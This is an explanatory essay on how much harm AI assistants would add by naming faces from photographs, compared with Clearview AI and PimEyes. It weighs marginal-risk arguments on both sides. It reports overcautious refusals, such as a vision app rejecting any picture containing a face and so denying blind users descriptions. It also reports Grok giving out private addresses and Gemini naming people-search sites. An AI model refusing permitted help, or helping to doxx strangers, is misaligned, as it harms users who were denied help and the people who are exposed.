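# How much harm would AI assistants add by identifying faces, given Clearview AI and PimEyes?

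## Face search services, AI assistants and the meaning of marginal risk

Face search means using a photograph of a face to find other pictures of the same person on the web and often, through them, the person's name. Clearview AI, an American firm that sells searches to police forces and other government bodies, and PimEyes, a website that sells them to anyone, made the practice widely known. General-purpose assistants are chatbots and voice assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, that accept images and handle many other tasks. They could offer something similar to face search, but some developers have built theirs to refuse. The value of those refusals depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm assistants would add beyond what existing tools already make possible.

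Suppose a man photographs a woman he does not know on a train and wants to find out who she is. Clearview AI would probably serve him best, since it collects pictures from social networks, but he cannot get an account unless he works for an agency that has one. PimEyes requires only a subscription. He uploads the picture and gets links to public web pages that show similar faces. He has to find her name himself by opening a link, such as one to her employer's staff page or a local news report about a half-marathon. If her face appears only behind a login, he will probably find nothing. If he gives Claude the same picture, it can describe her coat and the carriage but will decline to name her.

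Blackburn (2025), a US senator, wrote to the owner of PimEyes to object that a group of activists had used the site to identify at least 20 officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. One of the activists, Dominick Skinner, claimed that a search could succeed when only 35 per cent of a face was visible. Skinner is a campaigner, and the senator got his figure from a press report. A group with time to check its results is also better placed to identify someone than a lone user with one blurred picture. Still, the case shows that people with no official access can already identify strangers who would rather stay unknown.

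### How a face search works

The software first detects the face in the photograph, crops it, and rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts the crop into a face template, also called a faceprint or an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred. Engineers train the network so that two photographs of the same person, even in different light or at different ages, produce more similar templates than photographs of different people do.

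Next the system compares the new template with a gallery, the stored set of templates from all the pictures that the operator has collected. A common measure of closeness between two templates a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is high for two pictures of the same face and low for most pairs of different faces. The operator sets a threshold, and the system discards every picture that scores below it. It ranks the rest by score and returns them with links to the pages where they appear.

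Lawyers for Clearview AI described much the same process to a US House committee. They wrote that the company's neural network turns each photo into a searchable "numerical hash" and that the company keeps the hashes and photos on separate servers. They stressed that the app does not match names to photos. They also mentioned that roughly a tenth of the indexed pictures carry metadata on where the photographer stood, which in an index of billions means hundreds of millions of pictures with a location.

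Giorgi Gobronidze, who owns PimEyes, says it does no biometric matching, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. He says it instead keeps 3.5 billion "photographic indexes", which record general visual properties such as shapes, colour profile, contrast and focal length. This is hard to reconcile with what the site does. PimEyes finds similar faces across different pictures, which requires some numerical description of the face itself, whereas an index of colours and contrast would find copies of one picture. The wording makes no difference to the person being identified, but it may matter a good deal in court, where privacy law can depend on whether data count as biometric.

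Face verification checks whether two photos show the same person, a one-to-one comparison. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses it to check the identity of some users. The Next Web article *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes how a contractor computes a template from the user's selfie and matches it against the user's passport or driving licence. Face identification, which Clearview AI and PimEyes sell, is a one-to-many search that finds who a person is among many candidates. A company can therefore use face templates to confirm who its customers are and still refuse to identify other people for them, as Anthropic does.

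Identification is also much harder to do without error, because the number of wrong matches grows with the size of the gallery. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts as a match. A search of a gallery with N templates of other people returns an average of N × f wrong matches, where f is the false match rate. At an illustrative rate of one in a million, a border gate that makes a single comparison would let a random impostor through once in a million attempts. A search at the same threshold would return about 3,500 wrong faces from a gallery of 3.5 billion templates and about 70,000 from a gallery of 70 billion.

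The operator would need a false match rate under one in 3.5 billion to bring the expected number of wrong matches below one in the smaller of these galleries. A threshold that strict also discards more true matches, especially those from blurred, angled or old pictures. Ranking the results helps when the person searched for is in the gallery, since her pictures should appear first. When she is not, every result is someone who resembles her, and the user may have no way to know that she is missing.

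### Who runs the two services, and who may use them

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview AI, which copies pictures of people from public web pages without asking them. When the company became widely known, Fortune (2020) reported that its database held 3 billion images from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and similar sites. Its customers then included Walmart and the National Basketball Association as well as ICE and the US Department of Justice.

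The index has since grown more than twentyfold. Ton-That said it held 50 billion images in Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, up from 40 billion the previous November, and that police searches had doubled in a year to 2 million. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records a February 2026 contract that gives US Customs and Border Protection access to more than 60 billion images, and Clearview's own profile on Biometric Update now lists more than 70 billion. These figures are Clearview's and count pictures, so the number of different people in the index is smaller.

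Clearview's index has grown, but its customer base has narrowed, and it now presents itself as a supplier to government agencies. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs* reports that Ton-That stepped down as chief executive and was replaced jointly by Schwartz and Hal Lambert, an early investor, whose main aim is to win US federal contracts.

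PimEyes began in Poland in 2017. Its founders, the software engineers Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, sold it in 2020 after controversy over its policies. Biometric Update noted that for a time the site's terms and conditions referred to its owner only as "the Operator". Gobronidze, a Georgian legal scholar, later bought PimEyes. In *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, he said he had sold real estate to help pay for it, and put the database at around 2 billion unique faces. *PimEyes bans children's biometric searches*, a later notice from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, gives a figure of nearly 3 billion. Clearview's figure of 70 billion counts images rather than faces, so the ratio between the two does not show how their coverage compares.

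The sources of the pictures matter more than their number. According to Biometric Update, PimEyes takes faces from blogs, news reports and similar pages, but not from social media. Gobronidze, answering Blackburn's letter in Biometric Update, added that the site does not index platforms that require a login and that nobody can search it by name, email address or telephone number. Both services could therefore find a person who has appeared in a local newspaper, but Clearview may be the only one that could find someone whose face appears only on her own public Instagram page.

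The harm an assistant would add therefore depends on which of the two services a person can already use. A detective with a Clearview account would gain little from an assistant that named faces. A jealous former partner, like nearly everyone else, has no such account and, of the two services, can use only PimEyes. PimEyes is only a partial substitute, since an assistant that could connect faces with social media would identify people whom PimEyes misses.

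### What assistants do with the same photograph

Anthropic has published the plainest rule. *Vision*, its current guide to image input, states that developers cannot use Claude to name people in images and that the model refuses such requests. The rule makes no exception for celebrities or for users with a good reason.

The company's wider rules depend more on consent and purpose. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users may not track people by facial recognition without their consent, collect biometric data without permission, or unmask anonymous people to harass or harm them. The policy allows tracking that people have agreed to, including in consumer apps where a user has opted in. Its present version dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms. Anthropic applies a flat ban to agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with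 tools such as a web browser. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits the use of facial recognition software and websites, so a user may not have Claude search PimEyes for him.

OpenAI's written rules are less clear about the man on the train. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November, prohibit facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. He has a single photograph and is not building a database or scanning a crowd. The nearest rule that might cover him is a general one against compromising other people's privacy, for instance by profiling them or distributing their private information without authorisation. If ChatGPT declines to give him a name, the refusal rests on that general rule or on how OpenAI trained the model, and OpenAI could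 change the training without changing the policy.

In 2023 OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal said that GPT-4 could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, but did not match faces with pictures on the internet as Clearview AI and PimEyes do. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI held the feature back partly because some jurisdictions require consent for the use of biometric data. It is difficult to check from outside how well the present model follows this restriction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model was generally safer than its predecessor when tested on disallowed requests that combine text and pictures. The tests covered unsafe image requests as a class, so they do not show how often the model would name a stranger.

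Amazon has a similar policy to Anthropic's. AWS's *Image understanding limitations* says that its Nova models will refuse to identify or name individuals in images, documents or videos. Practice at Google, xAI and Meta is less clear. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan in a street photograph, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named them correctly and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave both names in the wrong order. Because the couple are famous and newer models have replaced all four, these results are not evidence that Gemini or Meta AI would name a private person today. They also don't cover xAI's Grok. They do suggest that each developer decides whether its models refuse, and that the industry has not agreed on a common rule.

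### Marginal risk

Researchers most readily approach this question with a framework from a dispute about open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that much of the work on the dangers of open models had not compared them with existing alternatives. A model that gives accurate facts about a pathogen, for example, adds little danger if the same facts are on the public web. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which a technology increases the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search, and they set out six steps for assessing it. They checked seven earlier misuse studies and found six incomplete by this standard. In their view, this did not make the six studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had raised the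 risk. The same steps can be applied to face identification with little change.

The analyst starts by specifying who would misuse the tool, with what resources and by what method. "Loss of privacy" is too vague a threat to assess. A stalker with a snapshot from a café wants a name and an address. A fraudster may want only enough detail to pass as an acquaintance, and activists who expose officers want a list they can publish. They have different alternatives available, so the marginal risk may differ in each case.

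The existing risk is the next factor, meaning how often such people already succeed with PimEyes or by other means. The evidence is scattered. Skinner's group named at least 20 officers. According to the IAPP notice, Gobronidze said PimEyes had deleted 200 accounts over inappropriate searches for minors. Both numbers cover only cases that were noticed, so they are evidence that misuse happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

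The next step is to consider existing defences. PimEyes has stopped searches for minors, Clearview limits its clientele, and laws on biometric data apply in some places. Practical obscurity is an older defence that depends on no law or company. It protects people when information about them exists but is hard to find or connect. According to Biometric Update, Blackburn complained that PimEyes collects and links information that used to be scattered, and Gobronidze replied that every link leads to a page that is already public. Both statements can be true. The disagreement is over whether the scattering protected anyone, and people's answers to that will affect how much of the present risk they attribute to face search.

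The analyst weighs the evidence of added risk only after this groundwork. If a thousand people with bad intent used an assistant to trace a stranger in one year, and six hundred of them would otherwise have done it through PimEyes, the assistant would have added four hundred cases, plus any extra harm it did in the other six hundred by being quicker or more thorough. The substitution rate is the share of cases that would have happened anyway, 60 per cent in this invented example, and much of the argument about assistants is about its size.

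Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers had long had comparable tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had served the same purpose for many years, but the new models let people without skill produce such images of a specific person. The marginal risk therefore depends on how many people could and would use each tool, not just on whether an older tool has the same function. It is open to dispute whether face search is more like the software case or the image case in this respect.

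In the fifth step, the analyst considers how easily new defences could counter the new risk. Companies that host their own assistants, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, can observe requests, tighten refusals overnight and close accounts. A developer that has released a model's weights can do none of this for the copies already in circulation, and users can retrain those copies to remove refusals. The analyst would therefore assess ChatGPT naming faces differently from a downloadable model with the same ability.

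Last, the analyst has to state the assumptions and uncertainties. For face identification, the largest concerns the baseline, the set of existing tools and rules against which added harm is measured. Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. The analyst could compare an assistant with the world as it is, where any subscriber can use PimEyes, or with a world where regulators had shut PimEyes down. The analyst could also compare it with rival assistants, in which case the added harm shrinks with each rival that already names people from their faces. All of these comparisons are legitimate, but readers can't check an argument that doesn't specify which baseline it uses.

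The framework's designers acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, such as telling a blind user which friend has just come into the room. It also does not account for unforeseen dangers. Because it deals with intentional misuse, it leaves out a user who means no harm but accuses the wrong person because of a false match. Nor does it have an obvious place for a gradual change in how much anonymity people expect when they walk down a street.

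## The case that assistants would add little harm

The case for a low marginal risk rests on what a misuser would do if an assistant turned him down. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A stalker who is determined to identify a stranger can already use a cheap face search service, and that service is more accurate than an assistant.
2. If an assistant refuses to help him, he will use the service instead.
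3. The refusal therefore prevents little harm.
4. The same refusal denies honest users something they value.

The conclusion is that a developer that let its assistant name faces would add little harm and would give honest users a real benefit.

Nobody appears to have defended this whole argument in print, but parts of it are common. Meta has been planning Name Tag, a feature that would let wearers of its smart glasses identify other people through its assistant. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) quotes the company's comment that "some products already exist in the market". The security firm Kaspersky's post *Meta vs. privacy* quotes a similar comment from Meta: "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not." Meta doesn't claim in either comment that one more product would be harmless.

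Two readers made this point about a related ability, finding where a photo was taken. Commenting on Mark Tyson's article *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos*, one wrote "This is nothing new" and mentioned Google's image search. The other agreed that plenty of tools for the job already existed.

One can accept that the tools are already available and still reject the conclusion. *We need to talk about facial recognition*, a 2023 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that voluntary restraint by large companies "isn't a sustainable solution", partly because start-ups had begun to sell Clearview-like searches to the public. It proposed a law against using face recognition to identify total strangers, which would bind start-ups and assistants alike. In *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, the NPR reporter Bobby Allyn described a common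 expectation that the large companies would eventually follow the small ones, as they had with chatbots after ChatGPT. That forecast is about competition and could come true whether the added harm was small or large.

Most steps in this argument are factual claims. Researchers could measure how accurate each tool is, how many users turn to a face search service after an assistant refuses them, and how many honest users an assistant turns away. Measurement could not settle how much a benefit to a blind person should count against a stranger's wish to stay unknown.

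### Whether a better tool already exists

Evidence suggests that the dedicated services identify faces more accurately than chatbots, at least those without a database of faces to search. Allyn (2023) reported in *'Too dangerous'* that when he uploaded his own photograph to PimEyes, it returned some pictures that a Google search would also find and others that he had not known were online. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that GPT-4 did not recognise people who appeared in few pictures online, which left it far less capable than the dedicated services.

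Newer general AI tools still trailed dedicated face search in 2025. A reporter who investigates online deception wrote in Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* that dedicated face search typically gave the most accurate results. Google's AI Mode mistook the former Univision anchor Jorge Ramos for CNN's Anderson Cooper. There are also many dedicated services. Silverman (2025), also in Indicator, sent a questionnaire to nine.

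These comparisons would not hold for an assistant that could search a large gallery of faces. According to MacRumors, Meta considered having Name Tag identify people whom the wearer does not know but who have a public account on a Meta site such as Instagram. PimEyes leaves out social media, so a stalker would have a reason to prefer such an assistant. The claim that a better tool already exists therefore depends on the particular products compared and may stop being true. Researchers could check it at any time by giving both kinds of tool the same photographs of consenting volunteers, including some with little presence online, and counting the right and wrong names.

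### Whether a refused user goes elsewhere

The argument assumes that someone who would misuse an assistant knows face search services exist, is willing to pay for one, and wants the name badly enough to bother. A man who has followed his former partner for months may well meet all three conditions. Allyn reported in 2023 that stalkers had already used face search.

Other misusers are less committed. Understanding AI describes a man in a bar who asks a woman for her number and gets a polite refusal. He could photograph her, find out who she is, and turn up at her home or workplace the next day. The journalist Kashmir Hill, whom Allyn interviewed, imagined a passenger who bumps into someone on a train, looks up the person's name and writes nasty things about them online. Neither set out that day to identify anyone. Either might ask an assistant already open on their phone and give up if it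 declined.

Knowledge of the services is probably uneven too. The reader who told Tyson that plenty of tools existed said that "anyone who has dabbled with OSINT" was aware of them. OSINT, or open-source intelligence, means investigation using publicly available material, and most people have never tried it. There is also some evidence on how far price and effort deter people who do know of the services.

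So the argument may hold for stalkers but not for misusers in general. If nine in ten determined stalkers would turn to PimEyes when an assistant refused, but only one in ten idle users would, the amount of misuse assistants add depends on how many of each there are. A defender could reply that determined people do most of the serious harm, so total harm would rise much less than the number of searches. That is plausible for the passenger on the train, whose victim suffers some unpleasantness online, but less so for the man in the bar, who acts on impulse and may still end up at the woman's door.

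Researchers could test the assumption directly by asking participants to find the name of a consenting volunteer from a photograph, giving them an assistant that refuses, and recording how many find and pay for a face search service unprompted. Developers also have relevant usage records. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes how the company examined a sample of traffic from an early trial with over a thousand testers, partly to learn how people used the model to identify others. In that sample, 20 per cent of prompts asked for general explanations or descriptions. The category combined "who is this?" with questions about what or where something was, so the figure is weak evidence of the demand for names. A log of requests also would not record what people did after a refusal.

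### What refusals cost honest users

The best-documented harm from refusing to identify faces is to blind people. In March 2023 Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people with impaired vision, began testing Be My AI, an app that used GPT-4 to describe photographs. The trial grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers to 16,000 by September, when they were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly said they wanted to know what people looked like, in person, in social media posts and in their own pictures. OpenAI let the app describe faces but trained the model to refuse requests to identify them, which it did more than 98 per cent of the time in its internal tests. The company said it hoped one day to let blind people identify others "just like sighted people do".

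David Redmond, who wrote about the trial for an Irish sight-loss organisation, found that for a while the app stopped blurring faces and instead rejected any picture that contained one. On AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple products, a man reported that the app had refused to describe a holiday photograph of his wife to protect her privacy, even though she was sitting next to him. Another user there pointed out that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, advertised face description as a help for the visually impaired, so honest users also look for alternatives when a tool refuses them.

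These complaints were about descriptions, however. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) shared users' frustration but added, "we aren't talking about facial identification". OpenAI soon restored the descriptions. More recently, *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* described how the blind journalist Milagros Costabel uses the app to assess her own appearance. The episode is good evidence that a clumsy refusal does harm, but a developer can avoid that harm and still decline to name people.

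Blind people also want names. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) reports that face recognition was among the features participants requested most often when Facebook developed automatic picture descriptions for screen readers. Facebook first withheld it because of concerns about other users' privacy, then later introduced it for people who chose to be recognised. The paper also argues that a name is unlikely to help a blind user much unless they know the person.

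Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, gave a similar account in July 2026. In Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, he said the blind community's most common request was "who's in the room with me?", by which they meant people they knew, not a global database of faces. Bosworth has a product to promote, and Meta once planned to release Name Tag at a conference for the blind before offering it to the public. Independent research is consistent with his account, though. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) cites earlier work in which visually impaired people who tried a face recognition app preferred to recognise only their friends, to protect other people's privacy.

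The moral case for telling blind users who is around them rests on equal access. *Fairness Issues in AI Systems that Augment Sensory Abilities* (2019) observes that face recognition could tell a blind person who is nearby or approaching, which may be no more than a person without a disability already knows. A sighted woman who walks into a café recognises her friends and perhaps an actor, but she cannot name the strangers. Equal access therefore supports a tool that recognises the people its user knows, and arguably celebrities, but not one that names everybody in the café.

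A blind passenger's right to travel with a guide dog overrides a taxi driver's objection to animals. Redmond asked whether a right to descriptions of faces should likewise override the wishes of people who do not want software to analyse them, and thought that society had not yet decided. His comparison is harder to extend to names, because the driver can see the dog and object, while a stranger may never learn that someone has looked her up.

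People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have difficulty recognising even familiar faces. "It can be very isolating," a specialist says in CU Anschutz's *What is prosopagnosia*, because others may mistake this for unfriendliness. Bosworth mentioned a related group, veterans with brain injuries who want to know who they are talking to and how they know that person. A face-blind commenter on the technology forum Hacker News wished for a completely offline tool to fill with photographs of friends.

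A tool limited to saved contacts would not cover every case. In a discussion of TidBITS's *The Privacy Risks of Facial Recognition in Smart Glasses*, another commenter described chatting with a woman who plainly knew him and his dog. He took her for a neighbour but could not place her. The tool would have helped only if he had saved her face at an earlier meeting. Bosworth proposes to deal with this by letting wearers store the faces of people who introduce themselves.

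Journalists and researchers, by contrast, often need to identify people they have never met. The Indicator reporter was investigating TikTok accounts that spread misinformation with apparent deepfakes of real people. Google Lens, which searches the web for similar pictures, often refused to help, and the reporter had to leave several of the people out of the article. An assistant that named faces could have identified them, if it was accurate. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (2025) tested whether chatbots could tell where and when pictures were taken and who took them, and concluded that they could offer clues but not replace fact-checkers.

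Someone who suspects a romance scam also has to search for a stranger. The suitor may have copied his pictures from another man's profile, and a face search might find that man's real name. This could greatly help someone who is about to send money, although it would expose a man who had no part in the fraud. Comparing two photographs would sometimes be enough, but Understanding AI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 refused to do even that.

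All these benefits raise a problem for the argument, because honest users can go to PimEyes too. If a refusal doesn't hinder a stalker because he can use PimEyes instead, it shouldn't hinder a journalist either. But the Indicator reporter hesitated to use dedicated services because of their "murky ownership and privacy practices", and a stalker is less likely to have such scruples. Blind users may also find it hard to work through a page of links while someone is walking towards them. Refusals could therefore hinder considerate people more than determined misusers, although nothing here indicates how much more.

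### Whether a monitored assistant could replace an unmonitored service

On a stronger version of the argument, assistants could reduce the harm that already occurs. The company behind an assistant can watch for abuse and close accounts, whereas a face search service in another country may do much less. If people moved their searches to the assistant, the company could at least notice misuse.

The services are hard to hold to account. Silverman asked nine of them about their ownership and how they handle uploaded pictures, and only four replied. But PimEyes was one of the four, and it has closed accounts over searches for children, so at least one service has some checks.

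Monitoring also has limits. A stalker and a woman checking on a date could upload the same sort of picture with the same question, and the company would struggle to tell them apart. It could more easily spot someone who submitted hundreds of faces or asked for a home address right after getting a name. Search records could help the police after a crime, if the victim or an investigator suspected a search. But they would also show who had looked for whom, which a dishonest employee or a hacker could exploit.

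The argument depends mostly on who would switch from PimEyes to an assistant. Journalists might leave a service they distrust, while people with something to hide would have a reason to stay with one that kept fewer records. The assistant could then take many of PimEyes's honest customers and few of its dangerous ones. Some misusers would still move, because they were careless or because the assistant was much easier to use. But an assistant easy enough to attract them would also attract people who had never searched for a stranger's face. The company would have to stop enough misuse in both groups to leave fewer victims than there are now.

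## The case that easier identification would add serious harm

Those who expect serious harm argue that the effort of identifying a stranger protects people, although nobody designed it to, and that an assistant would remove much of that effort. Most of the added harm would then come from people who would never have gone to PimEyes, rather than from existing misusers who had changed tools. American privacy lawyers developed the underlying theory well before chatbots, in disputes over paper records and the tracking of suspects.

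### How difficulty protects people

The phrase "practical obscurity" became known through *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on freedom of information. A CBS correspondent and a journalists' group had asked for the FBI's rap sheet on Charles Medico. State investigators had linked his family's firm to organised crime. A rap sheet summarises a person's arrests, charges and convictions, and the FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people. The journalists wanted only what was already on the public record and argued that Medico's privacy interest in it was close to zero.

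The justices disagreed. They saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. They added that the government would not have spent money compiling the files if the contents had been freely available. A similar argument could apply to face search, since people pay PimEyes for links to pages that anyone may open. However, the ruling is not a precedent against PimEyes, because the U.S. Supreme Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act and noted that whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy was a different question.

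Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, turned the idea into a general theory. He argued that prices, social norms and physical obstacles restrain people as law does, by making some conduct more burdensome. He called a fence an explicit structural constraint, because its owner put it up to keep people out. A latent structural constraint is a difficulty that arises unintentionally from the state of technology. One of his examples is a court file containing a person's social security number. Before such files went online, a snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the folders and read through possibly thousands of pages. Although anyone could do this once, so few people could do it routinely that lawmakers had little reason to forbid it.

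Searchable court websites removed that difficulty. Surden argued that the effect on the people in the files was comparable to repealing a privacy law, except that no legislature had voted for it. He also warned that the lack of a law does not necessarily mean legislators decided to leave people unprotected. They may have relied on the difficulty, perhaps without noticing.

In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) define online information as obscure if it lacks at least one of four things that people need to find or understand it: visibility to search engines, unprotected access, identification and clarity. For example, a local news site might publish a picture of a half-marathon with no names in the caption. Anyone can open the page, but someone who knows only a runner's face cannot use it to find the picture with an ordinary search engine, and the page would not tell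 him who she is. Face search lets him find the picture, and if it also finds a page that shows her face beside her name, he can identify her. Hartzog and Stutzman also asked whether a website that introduced searchable face recognition would break its promises to users who had uploaded photographs before anyone could search them that way.

They also argued that obscurity is the normal condition between strangers. They cite the evolutionary biologist Robin Dunbar, who estimated that a person can recognise about 2,000 others but know only about 150 of them well. People are therefore obscure to most of those they pass in a day, and they behave accordingly. Hartzog and Selinger (2026), in *On the Right to Obscurity*, say this lets people speak without fearing that every word will be used against them, protest without the government recording it in a database, and choose what to reveal to those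 they are close to.

Victims of abuse depend on obscurity more directly. Sharma, Kadri and Adler write in *Brokering Safety* that these victims need to hide their address, workplace and other details to be safe. Moving house or changing their name no longer achieves this, they write, because data brokers collect personal information and sell it, often cheaply. Face search makes hiding harder still. If a woman has changed her name, a former partner with an old photograph of her might find the new name on an employer's website, and he could already try this with PimEyes.

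### What a month of tracking costs

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, quantified the loss of one such protection. They began with *United States v. Jones*, in which police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito joked that in the eighteenth century this would have required a very tiny constable hidden in a coach. He observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "practical", because long surveillance cost so much that police seldom attempted it, but he gave no figures.

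If a federal agent's time is valued at $50 an hour, following a car through a city unnoticed costs $275 an hour, including running costs, because it takes five agents in five cars. A radio beeper on the suspect's car cuts this to two agents in one vehicle, at about $105 an hour. With a GPS device, nobody has to follow the car. Agents spend four hours fitting and removing the device, and there is a monthly fee of $40. Police could also ask the suspect's phone company for his location, for which Sprint charged $30 a month.

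| Method | Cost of 28 days | Multiple of the GPS cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | 770 |
| Radio beeper | $70,760 | 295 |
| GPS device | $240 | 1 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | 0.125 |

The figures exclude the price of equipment and the time spent studying the results. The beeper saved a lot of money but still required two agents around the clock. The cost fell steeply once tracking no longer needed agents constantly on duty.

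Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb for courts that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, and that the law should restrict police use of such a technique. The beeper passes this test because it was only roughly two and a half times cheaper than the five cars, but GPS fails. They admitted that the tenfold line was somewhat arbitrary. They also meant the rule for police searches under the US Constitution, so it does not settle what a private person may do with a phone or what OpenAI should let ChatGPT do.

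The method is still useful for faces because its result depends heavily on which technologies are compared. Bankston and Soltani compared GPS with the beeper, the previous generation of technology. They put phone tracking in the same generation as GPS, so it did not matter to them that one was less than ten times cheaper than the other. If PimEyes and a face-naming assistant also belong to one generation, the analyst would compare both with older methods, such as showing a photograph around town, and both would probably fail the test. If PimEyes counts as the older generation, the assistant saves much less money by comparison and might pass. Assessing marginal risk requires comparing the assistant with PimEyes, which gives the less alarming result.

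Surden's theory has a similar problem. He described structural constraints as roughly binary, preventing conduct while it is difficult and no longer hindering it once the difficulty is gone. If that were true of faces, PimEyes would already have destroyed the protection, and an assistant could do little further damage. Hartzog and Stutzman instead treat obscurity as a continuum, on which information can become easier to find by degrees. The case against assistants depends on their view, which is also more plausible here because PimEyes users must still subscribe, upload a photo and go through a page of links to find a name, and some presumably stop before they do.

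### What an assistant would change

An assistant that could find names would reduce the number of steps. The man on the train could ask one question, and the assistant might do all the searching and reading that PimEyes leaves to him. The time saved would matter little to a stalker with one target, but much more to a group that wanted to harass many people at once. Suppose the group has photographs of a hundred people at a demonstration, and that naming each person takes 20 minutes with PimEyes or one minute with an assistant. With these invented figures, the group would need about 33 hours to name everyone using PimEyes and less than two hours using the assistant.

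Users would also not have to pay separately, because they would already have the assistant for other purposes. This would mostly affect searches made out of curiosity. Someone who idly wonders who a fellow passenger is will rarely subscribe to a service to find out, but may ask if asking is free. Payment also leaves a record, which could deter a jealous husband whose wife reads the same bank statements. Having to pay does little to deter an organised group, since one subscriber can run the searches for everybody.

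Finally, the tool would already be open on the phone. Anger at a stranger may fade in fifteen minutes, and finding a face search service, registering and paying may take that long. An assistant would therefore probably make the most difference to impulsive misuse, like that of the man in the bar.

It is harder to say whether a small obstacle would stop a jealous man. If he sees an unfamiliar face in his girlfriend's holiday pictures and is only curious, it would, but if he is obsessed, it would not. There is some sign of demand for such searches. *Face Recognition in the Hands of Stalkers, Harassers, and Vigilantes*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, describes a programmer in China who claimed in 2019 to have catalogued 100,000 women from adult websites so that men could check whether their girlfriends were among them. He reportedly shut the project down after a public outcry. POGO also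 warned that "an app on any phone" could expose people who attend a union meeting or Alcoholics Anonymous. The person using the app there may be only a nosy acquaintance.

This sorting of misusers is an inference from whether each kind lacks time, money or patience, not a measurement. It also assumes that the assistant usually names private people correctly.

### Chatbots and data brokers

Justin Sherman, a scholar in residence at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, made the argument about home addresses in *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026). He was responding to a report that Grok had given out the addresses of private individuals. He urged chatbot companies not to help people use data brokers for doxxing, which means publishing or passing on someone's personal details so that others can harass them.

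Sherman argues, much as the Supreme Court has, that brokers make addresses easier to find even though, as they often point out in their defense, their information comes from public records. To get a paper record, a violent man would need to know roughly where his victim lived, go to a government office there, complete the paperwork and perhaps wait. To get the same address from a broker, he needs her name, possibly her approximate age, and a few dollars.

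Sherman himself then asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for someone's home address, and all four declined. He next asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find one. Gemini named four people-search websites. ChatGPT at first mentioned such services only as a category, and named ten when he asked a further question. Sherman thought ChatGPT's first answer slightly better, because each additional step takes the person searching more effort and Gemini had removed one.

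He conceded that a violent person could learn about the same websites from a search engine or social media, and he blamed the brokers for selling addresses. He objected to the chatbots because so many people use them for easy instructions. This worry is reasonable, but a one-question difference is a very small obstacle, and he didn't estimate how many people it would stop. He also tested each system with only one conversation.

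Sherman wrote about names and addresses, but his argument is stronger in one respect when applied to face identification. A people-search site is of little use to someone who has only a photograph, but someone who also has a name can buy the person's address and other details. An assistant that named strangers would therefore help its users find those strangers in data brokers' files, as PimEyes already does, even if it refused every request for an address.

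### Whether obscurity stops only the lazy

The main objection is that obscurity protects people only from those unwilling to make much effort. In a 2013 essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Hartzog and Selinger accepted that competent and determined people with the right tools will always find what they want, but argued that great effort deters "less committed folks". Another essay from the center applies the same reasoning to a Californian law that lets minors delete their own posts but not copies that others have reposted. Critics complained that the law could not erase a post that had gone viral, but it could still make many other embarrassing posts harder to find.

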